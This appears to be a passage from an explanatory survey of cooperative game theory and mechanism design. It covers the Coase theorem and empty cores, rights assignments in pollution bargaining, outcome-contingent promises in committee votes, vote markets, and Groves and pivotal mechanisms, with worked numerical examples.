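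Robson proves that, for every three-party bargain with an empty core, some set of positive transaction costs makes the core nonempty. In the laundry example, he supposes that an agreement between two firms costs 2⅔ and one among all three costs 3. The pairs are then worth 12⅓, 28⅓ and 33⅓, and the whole group is worth 37. Half the pairs' total is also 37, so the core contains exactly one division, (3⅔, 8⅔, 24⅔). But the costs use up 3 of the 5 that the firms could gain by cooperating, which leaves them with less than the 39 they would have if pairs could keep replacing one another for free.

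Guzzini and Palestrini consider another kind of cost. A firm that breaks an agreement may seem unreliable, which makes its next agreement more expensive. If this added cost is large enough, an agreement among all three firms is stable even with Aivazian and Callen's rising costs. Two firms that have already made a deal would also do better to bring in the third than to change partners. Guzzini and Palestrini acknowledge that the firms may still fail to reach an efficient agreement in the first place.

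### Is the theorem false?

The answer depends on what the theorem claims. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, takes it to mean that any equilibrium must be efficient if the group can make any joint decision at no cost. An empty core cannot refute this claim, which is then vacuously true because there is no equilibrium that could be inefficient.

This defence does not support the stronger claim that the parties will reach an efficient decision. To do so, they must settle on an outcome, but when the core is empty, every possible outcome faces an objection. Vind thought that, apart from a few special cases, a society could have both equilibria and efficiency only if it prevented individuals and pairs from acting in their own interest unless everyone affected gained. He considered this unrealistic and very hard to enforce by law. Coase's penalty clauses restrict the three firms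 in a similar way, but the firms agree to them voluntarily.

One could also define transaction costs as anything that prevents an efficient agreement. An empty core would then count as a transaction cost, and the theorem could never fail. Critics call this a tautology. Medema replies that every provable theorem is a tautology, and that economists should treat this one as a benchmark, not as a prediction or a guide to policy. But the broad definition hides a useful distinction between ordinary bargaining costs and an empty core. Easier negotiation would reduce bargaining costs but would not remove the laundry's problem, which exists even when negotiation is free. Aivazian and Callen (2017), in *The Coase Theorem and Core Theory*, stress that their approach helps explain why people adopt particular property rights and contracts.

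### Rights, vetoes and compensation

In the laundry example, the core is nonempty only if the polluters are liable, but the pattern is different with one polluter and several victims. Gonzalez, Marciano and Solal, in *The social cost problem, rights and the (non)empty core* (2017), describe rights by listing the coalitions that may sign a binding agreement about how much the polluter produces. The coalition of everyone always has this right, and so does any coalition that contains a smaller one with the right. Outsiders cannot stop a coalition from using its right.

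In a simple case of one of their examples, a factory has two neighbours. It chooses an activity level z between 0 and 1, earns 16√z and does 16z of damage to each neighbour.

| Whose joint value the activity maximises | Activity | Factory's profit | Damage to each neighbour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory alone | 1 | 16 | 16 | −16 |
| The factory and one neighbour | 1/4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
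| All three | 1/16 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The efficient activity level is 1/16 whoever holds the rights, but whether an agreement on it is stable depends on whose consent the factory needs:

- **Nobody's.** The factory can secure 16 alone. In one core outcome, each neighbour pays it 6 to reduce its activity to 1/16. The factory still has 16, and each neighbour loses 7 instead of 16.
- **Either neighbour's.** The factory and one neighbour can secure 8 − 4 = 4 by ignoring the other neighbour's losses. The two neighbours can secure 0 by refusing consent. Half the pairs' total is (4 + 4 + 0)/2 = 4, but the group has only 2, so the core is empty.
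- **Both neighbours'.** No smaller coalition can secure more than 0, so every division of 2 that leaves nobody below 0 is in the core.

Gonzalez and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With two or more victims, only two kinds of rights guarantee a core for every combination of profits and damage. Either the polluter is free to pollute, or it needs every victim's consent. Other rights may still produce a core in particular cases. With a single victim, these two kinds are the only possibilities, so the core always exists, as in Coase's original examples.

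The proof for a polluter who is free to pollute treats the balancing weights as a timetable in which each player has one unit of time. The time the polluter spends in coalitions without a given victim therefore equals the time that victim spends in coalitions without the polluter. During that time, the victim's coalitions expect the damage from unrestricted pollution. If we instead count the damage from the activity level the polluter agrees on with its other partners, which is never greater, the timetable's total value cannot fall. The new total is a weighted average of the whole group's value at different activity levels. This average cannot exceed the group's value at the best level, so the game is balanced.

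A second theorem shows that no assignment of rights can guarantee a nonempty core together with two other conditions. Under *no veto power for a victim*, the polluter and all the victims but one can still sign an agreement. Under *full compensation*, nobody ends up below 0 after damage and payments. Guaranteeing a nonempty core requires one of the two kinds of rights above, and each conflicts with one of these conditions. Requiring everyone's consent gives each victim a veto. If the polluter is free to pollute, it may be able to secure more than the whole group's total, as the factory does with 16 against 2, and the victims must then bear a loss.

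Gonzalez and Marciano show that whether the core is empty also depends on whether a deal can move the damage to someone else. For example, a rancher and one neighbour might agree to send the cattle onto another neighbour's field. If the polluter has the right to pollute, a core agreement always exists when damage cannot be moved, but may not exist when it can. Requiring the consent of every victim guarantees a nonempty core in both cases.

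### Bargaining in the laboratory

Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009), in *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, had people bargain in games with and without a core, under different assignments of initial rights. When the core was empty, significantly more agreements were inefficient and significantly more rounds involved cycling. The difference was especially large when rights were ill defined, so clear rights seem to help even when they do not create a core. Medema's *Appendix* lists these experiments among those in which people tended to divide payoffs evenly. This tendency may help people settle when the theory predicts endless objections.

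Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, provide further evidence from twelve sessions at Waseda University in Tokyo. Three people could make, accept or reject offers in any order, and an agreement needed the consent of everyone in the coalition. In one treatment they could also send public messages. In one game, all three together could earn 120, and the pairs could earn 90, 70 and 50. The core of that game is not empty, because half the pairs' total is 105, which is less than 120. If the pairs could earn 100, 80 and 70, half their total would be 125, which is more than 120, and the core would be empty.

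A nonempty core made agreement among all three much more likely, and the divisions were then often in the core. Many of the other divisions belonged to the *equal division core*, a larger set of outcomes that no coalition would block if it had to divide its worth equally. For example, dividing 120 equally gives each person 40, which is outside this set because the strongest pair could divide 90 and get 45 each.

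When people settled outside even this larger set, it was mostly because they overlooked what the weakest pair could do. The core assumes that people notice every profitable objection, so a division that some coalition could block may survive in practice because nobody in that coalition thinks of blocking it.

### Measuring the distance from stability

A game with an empty core may be close to having one. One way to measure the distance is to ask how large a penalty for leaving would be enough to keep the group together. Suppose that any coalition smaller than the whole group loses ε if it blocks. An outcome x that divides v(N) is then stable if

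x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every smaller coalition S.

The *least core* is the set of outcomes that satisfy these conditions with the smallest possible ε. In the committee under majority rule, adding the conditions for the three pairs gives 2 × 1 ≥ 4 − 3ε, so ε must be at least 2/3. The only outcome that satisfies the conditions with ε = 2/3 is (−7/3, 5/3, 5/3), in which the reform passes and members 2 and 3 each pay 1/3 to member 1. At this outcome, every pair could gain 2/3 by blocking.

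In the laundry example the smallest ε is also 2/3, or about $667. The division (4.75, 9.75, 25.5) needs a slightly larger penalty of $750, the most any pair could gain by leaving. Coase's penalties of $10,000 and $20,000 were much larger than necessary.

Another way is to reward the group for staying together. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009), Yoram Bachrach and colleagues imagine an outsider who adds money only if the whole group cooperates. The *cost of stability* is the smallest subsidy that creates a core. It equals the most that coalitions can earn under any balanced timetable, minus what the whole group already has. Under majority rule, the committee needs 2 and has 1, so the cost is 1. The laundry example needs 41 and has 40, so a subsidy of $1,000 would make (5, 10, 26) stable.

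Both subsidies are 1 in their own units. The subsidy is a quarter of what cooperation adds to the members' separate worths in the committee, and a fifth in the laundry example.

The same calculation works for a fixed pot. If any q of n equal voters can take a pot of 1, each must receive at least 1/q on average, so the cost of stability is n/q − 1. This cost is half the pot for three voters under majority rule, and a third of the budget for the six founding members of the European Community, where 12 of 17 votes were needed. France, Germany and Italy would each receive a third of the original budget, and Belgium and the Netherlands a sixth each, so any winning coalition would already have at least the original budget.

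## Can promises made before a vote make the efficient decision stable?

Coase's remedy for endless recontracting was a contract with penalties. A committee can use a simpler device, the *outcome-contingent promise*, which is an enforceable promise to pay another member if a particular alternative wins. In the opening example, member 1 defeated the reform by promising member 2 a payment of 2.5 if it failed. Lazrak and Zhang show that promises from the reform's supporters can protect it under majority rule, even though the core is empty. Their result depends on who may withdraw a promise.

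### A round of promises, then a vote

In the model, all members first announce simultaneously how much they will pay each other member if the reform passes and how much if it fails. No amount can be negative, so nobody can commit another member to pay. The committee then votes, and the reform passes if at least κ of the n members support it. Everyone knows everyone's values and votes for the outcome that is better for them after the promised payments. Members who are indifferent vote for the reform.

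A promise works like an amendment that gives a legislator a reason to support the final bill. The legislator gets the benefit only if the bill passes, regardless of who voted for it.

Let rᵢ be the net amount that member i receives if the reform passes, and sᵢ the net amount if it fails. Member i votes for the reform when uᵢ + rᵢ ≥ sᵢ.

### If members can withdraw promises freely

Suppose first that members may change their own promises however they like. A Nash equilibrium is then a set of promises in which no member can gain by changing only their own. Lazrak and Zhang prove that the three-member committee with values (−3, 2, 2) and majority rule has no such equilibrium.

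For example, suppose members 2 and 3 each promise 1 to member 1 if the reform passes, which would make the utilities (−1, 1, 1). Both still support the reform, so it passes without member 1's vote. Member 2 can therefore withdraw the promise and get 2 instead of 1, and member 3 has the same reason to withdraw. But once both withdraw, member 1 can again defeat the reform by promising 2.5 to one of them.

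The proof covers all possible promises in three cases:

- **The reform fails.** At least two members must then prefer the status quo. Promises only move money around, so the reform is still worth 1 more in total, and the third member must prefer it by more than 1. That member can promise the others enough for all three to prefer the reform by 1/3.
- **The reform passes and someone has to pay.** Usually the payer can cut the payment safely, because the recipient's vote is unnecessary or the recipient would support the reform for less. The exception is when one member opposes the reform and another is exactly indifferent. The opponent can then defeat it by promising the indifferent member a tiny sum if it fails.
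- **The reform passes and nobody has to pay.** The utilities are (−3, 2, 2). After offsetting any promises already attached to the status quo, member 1 can win a no vote for 2.5.

### If withdrawal needs consent

Lazrak and Zhang next assume that members can add promises freely but can reduce one only if the recipient agrees. A coalition blocks a set of promises if all its members gain from changing it in these ways. Anyone who agrees to accept less counts as a member of the coalition. A set of promises that no coalition can block is a strong Nash equilibrium when deviations are limited to these changes.

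They prove that such promises always exist and that the reform passes under all of them. Promises are stable exactly when every coalition C with at least n − κ + 1 members satisfies

Σ (uᵢ + rᵢ) ≥ Σ sᵢ, summing over the members of C.

Once the promises are in place, the reform must be worth at least as much in total as the status quo to every coalition with enough votes to defeat it. Promises attached to the reform are enough for this, so we can set every sᵢ to 0. The condition is then that no coalition able to defeat the reform has a negative total utility from it.

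The condition is necessary. If such a coalition had a negative total, its members could promise one another payments, due if the reform fails, that would make all of them prefer the status quo. They would then vote the reform down.

To see why the condition is sufficient, suppose it holds but some coalition blocks by adding promises. Outsiders promise the coalition nothing new, so its members cannot all gain unless they defeat the reform. They prefer the new outcome to the old one, or they would not have deviated. Everyone else who now votes no prefers it too, because they are rejecting a reform that would give them at least as much as before. But the coalition and these other no voters together have at most 0 when the reform is defeated, and they had at least 0 before, so they cannot all be better off. Allowing reductions with consent does not change which promises are stable.

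Supporters can satisfy the condition by compensating opponents in full and splitting the cost in proportion to their gains. In the committee, members 2 and 3 would each promise 1.5, leaving the three members with utilities of (0, ½, ½). No member's utility is below 0, so no coalition has a negative total. This works for any reform with a positive total value, whatever the quota.

### The cheapest stable promises

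Full compensation is more than the committee needs. Any two members can defeat the reform under majority rule, so the utilities must satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0.

The three utilities add up to 1, so each inequality means that the remaining member gets at most 1. Members 2 and 3 start with 2, so each must give up at least 1. The smallest stable promises are 1 from each of them to member 1, which gives utilities of (−1, 1, 1). Member 1 still loses from the reform but cannot profitably stop it, because member 2 would want more than 1 to vote no and stopping the reform would save member 1 only 1.

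| Promises if the reform passes | Utilities | Pairs that can block |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 2, 2) | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| Member 3 pays 1 to member 1 | (−2, 2, 1) | {1,3} |
| Members 2 and 3 each pay 2/3 to member 1 | (−5/3, 4/3, 4/3) | {1,2} and {1,3} |
| Members 2 and 3 each pay 1 to member 1 | (−1, 1, 1) | None |
| Members 2 and 3 each pay 1.5 to member 1 | (0, ½, ½) | None |

The conditions for the ordinary core differ only in requiring x₂ + x₃ to be at least 4, because members 2 and 3 could pass the reform and pay nothing. With binding promises, they can still pass it, but they must then pay the compensation they promised. They can avoid paying only by defeating the reform, which leaves them with 0, so x₂ + x₃ need only be at least 0.

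The promises also limit what members 1 and 2 can do together. They cannot cancel member 3's promise to member 1. If they defeat the reform, member 1 loses that payment as well as the one from member 2, so member 1 no longer has enough to gain.

The second row shows why both supporters have to pay. Without promises, members 1 and 2 have a total of −1, so a payment of 1 from member 3 is enough to stop them from blocking. But that payment leaves member 3 with only 1, so member 3 becomes cheaper to win over than member 2. Lazrak and Zhang call the extra payments that prevent this *higher-order preemption*.

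Curello and Jindani's fairness requirements select the division in the third row. Making this division binding is not enough to protect it, because member 1 can promise to pay 1.5 to member 2 if the reform fails. Member 1 then ends up with −1.5 instead of −5/3, and member 2 with 1.5 instead of 4/3.

Sometimes one strong supporter can make all the promised payments. In one of Lazrak and Zhang's examples, four members value a reform at (−5, 1, 2, 10), and it needs three votes to pass. The opponent and the weakest supporter could defeat it together, and their values sum to −4, so the promises must total at least 4. Member 4 can promise 3 to member 1 and 1 to member 2, which gives (−2, 2, 2, 6). Member 2 would vote for the reform unpaid, but the payment makes member 2 harder to win over to the other side. If member 4's value is 3 instead of 10, all three supporters must contribute. The cheapest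 promises then total 4.5 and can leave the members with (−½, ½, ½, ½).

If a reform would fail without promises, its supporters must promise the opponents payments equal to their total loss. With values of (−2, −1, 10), member 3 pays 3 under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, member 1 must get exactly 2 and member 2 exactly 1. Under majority rule, the whole 3 could go to either of them, because only one of their votes is needed. Lazrak and Zhang note that the US Congress restored earmarks, which fund projects in particular districts, while it was becoming more polarised. This fits their prediction that larger losses for opponents require larger payments, but many other things could explain the timing.

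Binding promises also reverse the effect of the quota. A higher quota lets smaller groups defeat the reform, which adds conditions for stability and so can only remove stable outcomes. Under unanimity, any member can defeat the reform, so a stable outcome must leave nobody below 0 and fully compensate member 1. In the ordinary core, by contrast, every such division was stable under unanimity and none was stable under majority rule.

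### What binding promises leave open

The restriction that keeps compensation in place can also keep an overpayment in place. Under majority rule, utilities of (1, 1, −1) satisfy all three inequalities. Member 3 pays 3 for a reform worth only 2 and would prefer the status quo, but cannot withdraw the promise alone or profitably persuade anyone else to defeat the reform. Lazrak and Zhang avoid such cases by considering only stable promises with the smallest total. They justify this by the cost and uncertainty of making promises, but no single member controls the total for the whole agreement.

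They also assume that members do not withdraw promises unilaterally. They do not explain the origin of this norm, but suggest that it could develop in a committee that votes on many issues, since anyone may be in the minority next time. A court could enforce promises in a bankruptcy, but legislators who trade favours may have to rely on their reputations alone.

The existence of stable promises also does not show how members would reach them. For the four-member committee with values (−5, 1, 2, 10), Lazrak and Zhang construct a two-step path in which each step benefits everyone who takes it. Member 1 first promises member 2 slightly more than 1 if the reform fails, which is enough to defeat the reform. Members 2 and 4 then respond together. Member 2 returns that promise, and member 4 promises 3 to member 1 and 1 to member 2 if the reform passes.

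Other sequences may cycle. The construction also does not cover committees that need higher-order preemption, such as the one with values (−3, 2, 2). In that committee, once member 1 has promised 2.5 to member 2, member 2 has no reason to help bring about the stable division, which would give member 2 only 1.

### Consensus among many alternatives

*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) lets members cut their own promises without the others' consent but gives everyone a veto. Members rank any number of alternatives, and one wins only if everyone ranks it first. Otherwise, the group gets a default alternative.

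In Kavner's model, a deviating coalition may change its own members' promises and vote however it likes. The outsiders' promises stay in place, but the outsiders take account of the coalition's changes and vote truthfully according to their new preferences. The coalition will deviate if at least one member gains and none loses. A stable agreement must also leave every participant at least as well off as truthful voting without promises would.

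The outsiders' votes do much of the work that consent does in Lazrak and Zhang's model. If a payer cuts a promise too far, the recipient no longer ranks the alternative first and the default wins. Kavner gives an example with five members:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Other alternative, no payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
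| Other alternative, member 5 pays 4 in total | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Member 5 promises to pay 2 to member 1 and 1 each to members 3 and 4 if the efficient alternative beats the default. The first four members are then indifferent between the two, and because ties go to the efficient alternative, they rank it first. If member 5 paid any recipient less, that recipient would prefer the default. The others cannot get more without member 5's agreement, since a veto would only bring back the default.

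Kavner proves that the consensus rule always has a stable agreement and that an efficient alternative wins in every such agreement. In these agreements, every member likes the winner at least as much as any other alternative after payments, and nobody can reduce a payment without losing the recipient's vote.

With two alternatives, this means anyone who receives money on balance gets exactly enough to be indifferent between them. In the three-member committee under unanimity, members 2 and 3 must pay member 1 exactly 3 between them, with neither paying more than 2. If the payments instead left each member with a utility of one third, either payer could cut the payment a little and member 1 would still vote yes. Lazrak and Zhang count that equal division as stable because the payer would need member 1's consent to cut the payment.

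Kavner also gives an algorithm for finding a stable agreement when the default is inefficient:

1. Order the alternatives by total value, and attach no payments to the default.
2. For each alternative worth less than the default, choose payments that scale everyone's utility from the default down by the same proportion, so that nobody prefers that alternative.
3. Take the alternative just above the default. Give anyone who would lose by switching from the default exactly enough to make up the loss. Those who would gain provide the money, and nobody pays more than he or she gains.
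4. Move to the next better alternative and do the same, comparing it with the previous alternative after payments. Continue until reaching the best one.

The total value never falls from one step to the next, so the winners can always compensate the losers. No member's utility falls either, so everyone is willing to rank the best alternative first. The running time is proportional to the number of members times the number of alternatives. It could still be long when each alternative combines many separate actions, as in planning routes for a fleet of vehicles, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of actions.

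Suppose two members get (2, 2) from the default, (5, 0) from alternative B and (1, 6) from alternative A. The algorithm starts with B and has member 1 promise 2 to member 2, which turns (5, 0) into (3, 2). Member 2 then has to promise 2 to member 1 for A, the most valuable alternative, which turns (1, 6) into (3, 4). Member 1 gets 3 from the final agreement, although the default would give only 2.

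This extra 1 depends on the assumption that outsiders vote truthfully. If member 2 cut the payment for A from 2 to 1.9, member 1 would get 2.9 from A and 3 from B, so member 1 would truthfully rank B first. There would be no consensus, and both would get 2 from the default. If member 1 voted strategically, however, member 1 would rank A first to get 2.9 instead of 2, and member 2 could therefore profit from the cut.

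Stability can also fail if outsiders cannot change their votes. Kavner gives an example in which one member values an alternative at 3 and the default at 0, while the other values the alternative at 0 and the default at 1. The first member promises a payment to win the second member's support, then cancels the payment. If the second member's vote stays fixed, the first member gains. The second member then gains by voting no, so no agreement lasts. Members therefore need to be able to respond when someone changes a promise.

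### Other voting rules

Kavner considers voting rules that treat all voters alike, select a single winner and never make a winning alternative lose because someone ranks it higher. Under any of these rules, only efficient alternatives can be stable, for the same reason that the core contains only efficient outcomes.

However, a stable agreement may not exist. Members can reduce their own promises in Kavner's model, so Lazrak and Zhang's argument about unilateral withdrawal applies too. The committee with values (−3, 2, 2) therefore has no stable agreement under majority rule. Kavner's existence theorem relies on the veto, which makes every recipient's support necessary.

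He gives a test for whether a coalition could switch from an efficient winner b to another alternative a, if everyone likes b at least as much as a after payments. For each member j, the test adds what j has promised to pay if a wins to what other members who are indifferent between a and b have promised to pay in that case. If the total exceeds the amount by which j prefers b, these members can redirect the money to j, and a would then win under some rule in the class. If no member's total is large enough for any alternative, no rule in the class allows such a switch.

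Suppose committee members 2 and 3 each promise to pay member 1 1.5 if the reform passes. With these promises, nobody prefers the status quo, and it has no payments attached that anyone could redirect, so no coalition can overturn the reform under any of these rules. But this test covers only switches to a different alternative. Under majority rule, member 2 can cancel their own promise and still get the reform.

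### Stable promises with known values

Kavner presents his equilibrium concept as a refinement of strategy-proofness. He requires that no group can profit from a joint deviation, instead of requiring honest reporting. He argues that this restores both efficiency and budget balance, which a strategy-proof rule cannot guarantee together, according to a classical theorem discussed in the next section. He says he is not contradicting the theorem.

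But Kavner's algorithm takes everyone's values as given, whereas strategy-proofness matters when values are private. If the group ran the algorithm on reported values, members could gain by lying. In the five-member example, member 1 values the efficient alternative at 2 and the default at 4. Reporting 0 instead of 2 would raise member 1's compensation from 2 to 4, and so member 1's final payoff from 4 to 6. The efficient alternative would still win, because its reported total of 15 would exceed the default's 13 and member 5 would still gain after paying 6.

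An agreement can thus be safe from groups whose members know one another's values, yet vulnerable to one person who misstates their own. Kavner's result is better understood as a solution to a bargaining problem with full information than as a stronger form of strategy-proofness. Lazrak and Zhang also assume full information, so their stable promises do not solve the problem of misstated values either.

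### Promises without coordination

Even with full information and enforceable promises, people acting separately may fail to reach an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study games in which players promise payments that depend on one another's actions, then choose what to do. In one example, two people each decide whether to contribute one unit of a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3.

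| First person's choice | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| Contributes | (2, 2) | (−1, 4) |
| Does not | (4, −1) | (0, 0) |

Without promises, neither player contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, then contributing is at least as good for each player as not contributing, whatever the other does. The efficient outcome is therefore an equilibrium of the second stage.

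But neither person wants to make that promise if the other does. Suppose the second person has promised 2 as before. The first can instead promise slightly more than 1 for each unit that *either* of them contributes. The first person then won't contribute, because doing so would mean having to pay more, but the second finds it just worthwhile to contribute alone for the payment. The first person ends up with almost 3 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

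Jackson and Wilkie generalise this using a player's *solo payoff*, the most the player could get if nobody else could make promises. In a two-player game, each player can offset the other's promises and then add the promises that would be best if only that player could make them. A lasting agreement must therefore give each player at least their solo payoff. In the example, each solo payoff is 3, but the total is never more than 4, so the players cannot both get 3. In equilibrium, they can therefore only randomise among promises, and the results are inefficient.

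Promises can even disrupt an outcome that was already efficient. In another of their games, one equilibrium gives each player 2. Each player also has a favourite outcome, which gives that player 3 and the other nothing, and can use promises to steer the game towards it. The solo payoffs are again 3, so the efficient equilibrium does not survive. By contrast, when two players only need to coordinate on the outcome they both like best, the efficient equilibrium survives and the inefficient one does not.

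Both of these failures involve two players, and Jackson and Wilkie find efficiency easier to support with three or more. But a larger committee can still end up with an inefficient outcome if its members don't coordinate. In an example from Lazrak and Zhang, three members value a reform at (−4, 2, 3) and must approve it unanimously. If nobody has promised anything, neither supporter values the reform enough to promise member 1 the required 4 alone, so the inefficient status quo is a Nash equilibrium. If the supporters act together, with member 2 promising 1 and member 3 promising 3, the reform passes with utilities of (0, 1, 0).

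The form of the promise also matters. Jackson and Wilkie's players can promise to pay for particular actions, while Lazrak and Zhang's members can promise to pay only for an outcome of the vote. Everyone with a promise tied to the reform has a stake in whether it passes. Lazrak and Zhang do not know whether stable promises always exist when payments depend on how individual members vote.

### Markets for votes

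Selling votes outright creates a different problem, because a vote has value only if it can change the result. Suppose member 1 buys one vote in the three-member committee and so controls two of the three. The last vote is now useless to its owner, who would sell it at any positive price, but member 1 has no reason to buy it. At a price of zero, nobody has a reason to sell a vote that might matter. An ordinary market therefore has no price at which supply equals demand. Promises unravel for a similar reason, since members stop paying for support they do not need.

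Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, avoid this problem by letting members choose at random how many votes to buy or sell, and requiring supply to equal demand only on average. They construct such an equilibrium for a choice between two alternatives. Whenever members trade votes in this equilibrium, one member ends up with a majority and decides alone.

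They also tested the theory in a laboratory, using a continuous double auction in which participants could see each other's offers for votes and post or accept offers at any time. In theory, the market does worse than simple majority voting if the committee is large enough or if the members' values are not very unequal, because a dictator can override many people with similar stakes on the other side, who would normally win under majority rule.

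Buying votes can prevent an inefficient decision when one member has far more at stake than the rest. If a reform were worth (−10, 2, 2) to the three members, majority rule would pass it at a total loss of 6, but member 1 could block it by buying one vote. With values of (−3, 2, 2), the same purchase would defeat an efficient reform, as member 1's promise did in the opening example.

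## Can a decision rule be truthful, efficient and balance its budget?

Lazrak and Zhang's stable promises work only if members know one another's values. If the values are private, the group has to ask for them, and members may lie. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves designed payments that make honesty the best choice for every member and always lead to the efficient alternative. However, these payments do not generally add up to zero.

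### Paying each member what the others gain

A *Groves mechanism* asks every member to report a value for each alternative and chooses the alternative a* with the greatest reported total. Member i then receives

tᵢ = (the others' total reported value for a*) + hᵢ,

where hᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on member i's own. If tᵢ is negative, the member pays.

Member i's utility is therefore

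uᵢ(a*) + (the others' total reported value for a*) + hᵢ.

Member i cannot influence hᵢ, so he or she wants the alternative that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. An honest report makes the mechanism choose that alternative, so a false report cannot produce a greater sum. This holds whatever the others report, so the rule is strategy-proof.

The simplest version sets every hᵢ to 0. In the three-member committee with values (−3, 2, 2), the reform passes, member 1 receives 4, and members 2 and 3 pay 1 each. Each member ends up with a net gain of 1, but an outsider has to supply the missing 2.

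The *pivotal mechanism*, which Clarke proposed, avoids such deficits. It charges each member the loss that his or her report imposes on the others:

- **Member 1** pays nothing, because members 2 and 3 would pass the reform anyway.
- **Member 2** pays 1. Without member 2, the others would keep the status quo, which is worth 1 more to them than the reform.
- **Member 3** pays 1 for the same reason.

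Member 1 could still stop the reform by reporting a value below −4. But the others would then lose a total benefit of 4, so member 1 would have to pay 4 to avoid a loss of 3.

| How the reform passes | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Money from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groves mechanism with every hᵢ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pivotal mechanism | −3 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cheapest stable promises | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

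Under the pivotal mechanism, members 2 and 3 pay a total of 2, which must leave the committee. The members' utilities then add up to −1, less than if they had kept the status quo and paid nothing. The whole committee can block this outcome by passing the reform and keeping the 2.

Members 2 and 3 do equally well under the cheapest stable promises, where they also pay 1 each, but there the money goes to member 1. If the pivotal mechanism also gave their payments to member 1, member 1 would have a reason to lie. A report of −3.5 would raise the payments to 1.5 each, the reform would still pass, and member 1 would end up with 0 instead of −1.

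### Why no other payments work

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, if members may have any values, only Groves payments make efficient choice strategy-proof. Holmstrom's *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) extended this to smaller sets of possible values, as long as they are smoothly connected. This includes convex sets, so the result holds whenever each member's value can be anything between two limits.

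The reason is easy to see with two alternatives. Let T be the others' total reported value for the reform, so that the efficient rule passes it when uᵢ is above −T. Two reports by member i that lead to the same decision must also lead to the same payment, because otherwise the member would always give the better-paid one. Member i therefore receives some amount r if the reform passes and some amount s if it fails. Members with values just above −T must prefer to see it pass, and those just below must prefer to see it fail. A member with a value of exactly −T must then be indifferent, so −T + r = s, or

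r = s + T.

This is a Groves payment with hᵢ = s. If no report by member i can change the decision, there is only one payment, and it fits the formula for some hᵢ.

The argument fails if there are gaps between the possible values. Suppose the committee knows that each member values the reform at either 2 or −3. The total is then positive exactly when at least two members value it at 2, so majority voting without payments is efficient. It is also strategy-proof, and its budget balances trivially. Holmstrom gives another example in which uniqueness fails, and *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a wider family of payments for sets of values with gaps.

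### Why the budget cannot balance

Now suppose that each member's value can be anything from −3 to 2, so that only Groves payments will do. Let W be the greatest total value available, which is the reform's total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. When we add up the payments to all n members, each member's value for the chosen alternative appears n − 1 times, so

t₁ + … + tₙ = (n − 1)W + h₁ + … + hₙ.

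If the budget balances, the left-hand side is always 0, so W must equal −(h₁ + … + hₙ)/(n − 1), a sum of functions that each leave out one member's report.

The eight cases in which each member's value is either 2 or −3 show that this is impossible for three members. A case gets a plus sign if an even number of members have −3 and a minus sign otherwise. Any function that leaves out member 1's report has a signed sum of zero, because the cases come in pairs that differ only in member 1's value, and within each pair the function is the same but the signs are opposite. The same is true of functions that leave out member 2's or 3's report. If the budget always balanced, the signed sum of W would therefore be zero too.

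| Members with −3 | Number of cases | W in each case | Contribution to the signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | +6 |
| One | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 6 − 3 + 0 − 0 = 3, so no Groves mechanism can balance the budget in all eight cases. The proof also works for projects with a cost if we subtract an equal share of the cost from each member's value.

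The same calculation gives a lower bound on the imbalance. With three members, the payments add up to 2W plus the h terms, so their signed sum is 2 × 3 = 6. The sizes of the surpluses and deficits in the eight cases must therefore add up to at least 6, an average of 0.75 per case. The pivotal mechanism achieves this minimum by collecting 2 in each of the three cases with a single opponent and nothing in the others. Another choice of h could spread the imbalance differently but not reduce the average.

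Weakening the truthfulness requirement does not necessarily make a balanced budget possible. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, requires only that honesty be best on average when everyone else is honest, for every distribution from which the members' values might come. With more than two members, an efficient rule that treats them all alike still cannot balance its budget. Balance becomes possible if the group knows the distribution and can tailor the payments to it.

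### Waste in large groups

The pivotal mechanism collects money only from members who are pivotal, meaning that the decision would be different without their report. Many members can be pivotal at once. In a committee of 103, suppose that 62 members value a reform at 2 and 41 value it at −3. The total value is 124 − 123 = 1, as in the committee of three. Every supporter is pivotal and pays 1, so the committee loses 62 to pass a reform worth 1.

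Such close results are rare in large groups. Hellwig considers a project whose cost grows in proportion to the number of members and whose value to each member has an upper limit. A member can be pivotal only if the project's total value is so close to its cost that one person could change the decision. As the group grows, the difference between total value and cost usually becomes much larger than any one person's stake. Hellwig proves that the probability of collecting any surplus falls to zero, and so does the expected surplus per member, as Green and Laffont had found under narrower assumptions.

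### Balancing the budget by ignoring someone

A group that cannot let any money go to waste can give up some efficiency instead. It chooses one member in advance, ignores that member's report, and runs the pivotal mechanism among the others. The ignored member receives whatever the others pay, so no money leaves the group. The others have no reason to lie under the pivotal mechanism, and the ignored member has none because their report has no effect.

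Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call this member a *sink*. The choice of sink matters a great deal in the three-member committee:

| Sink | Decision | Payment | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Reform | None | (−3, 2, 2) |
| Member 2 | Status quo | Member 1 pays 2 to member 2 | (−2, 2, 0) |
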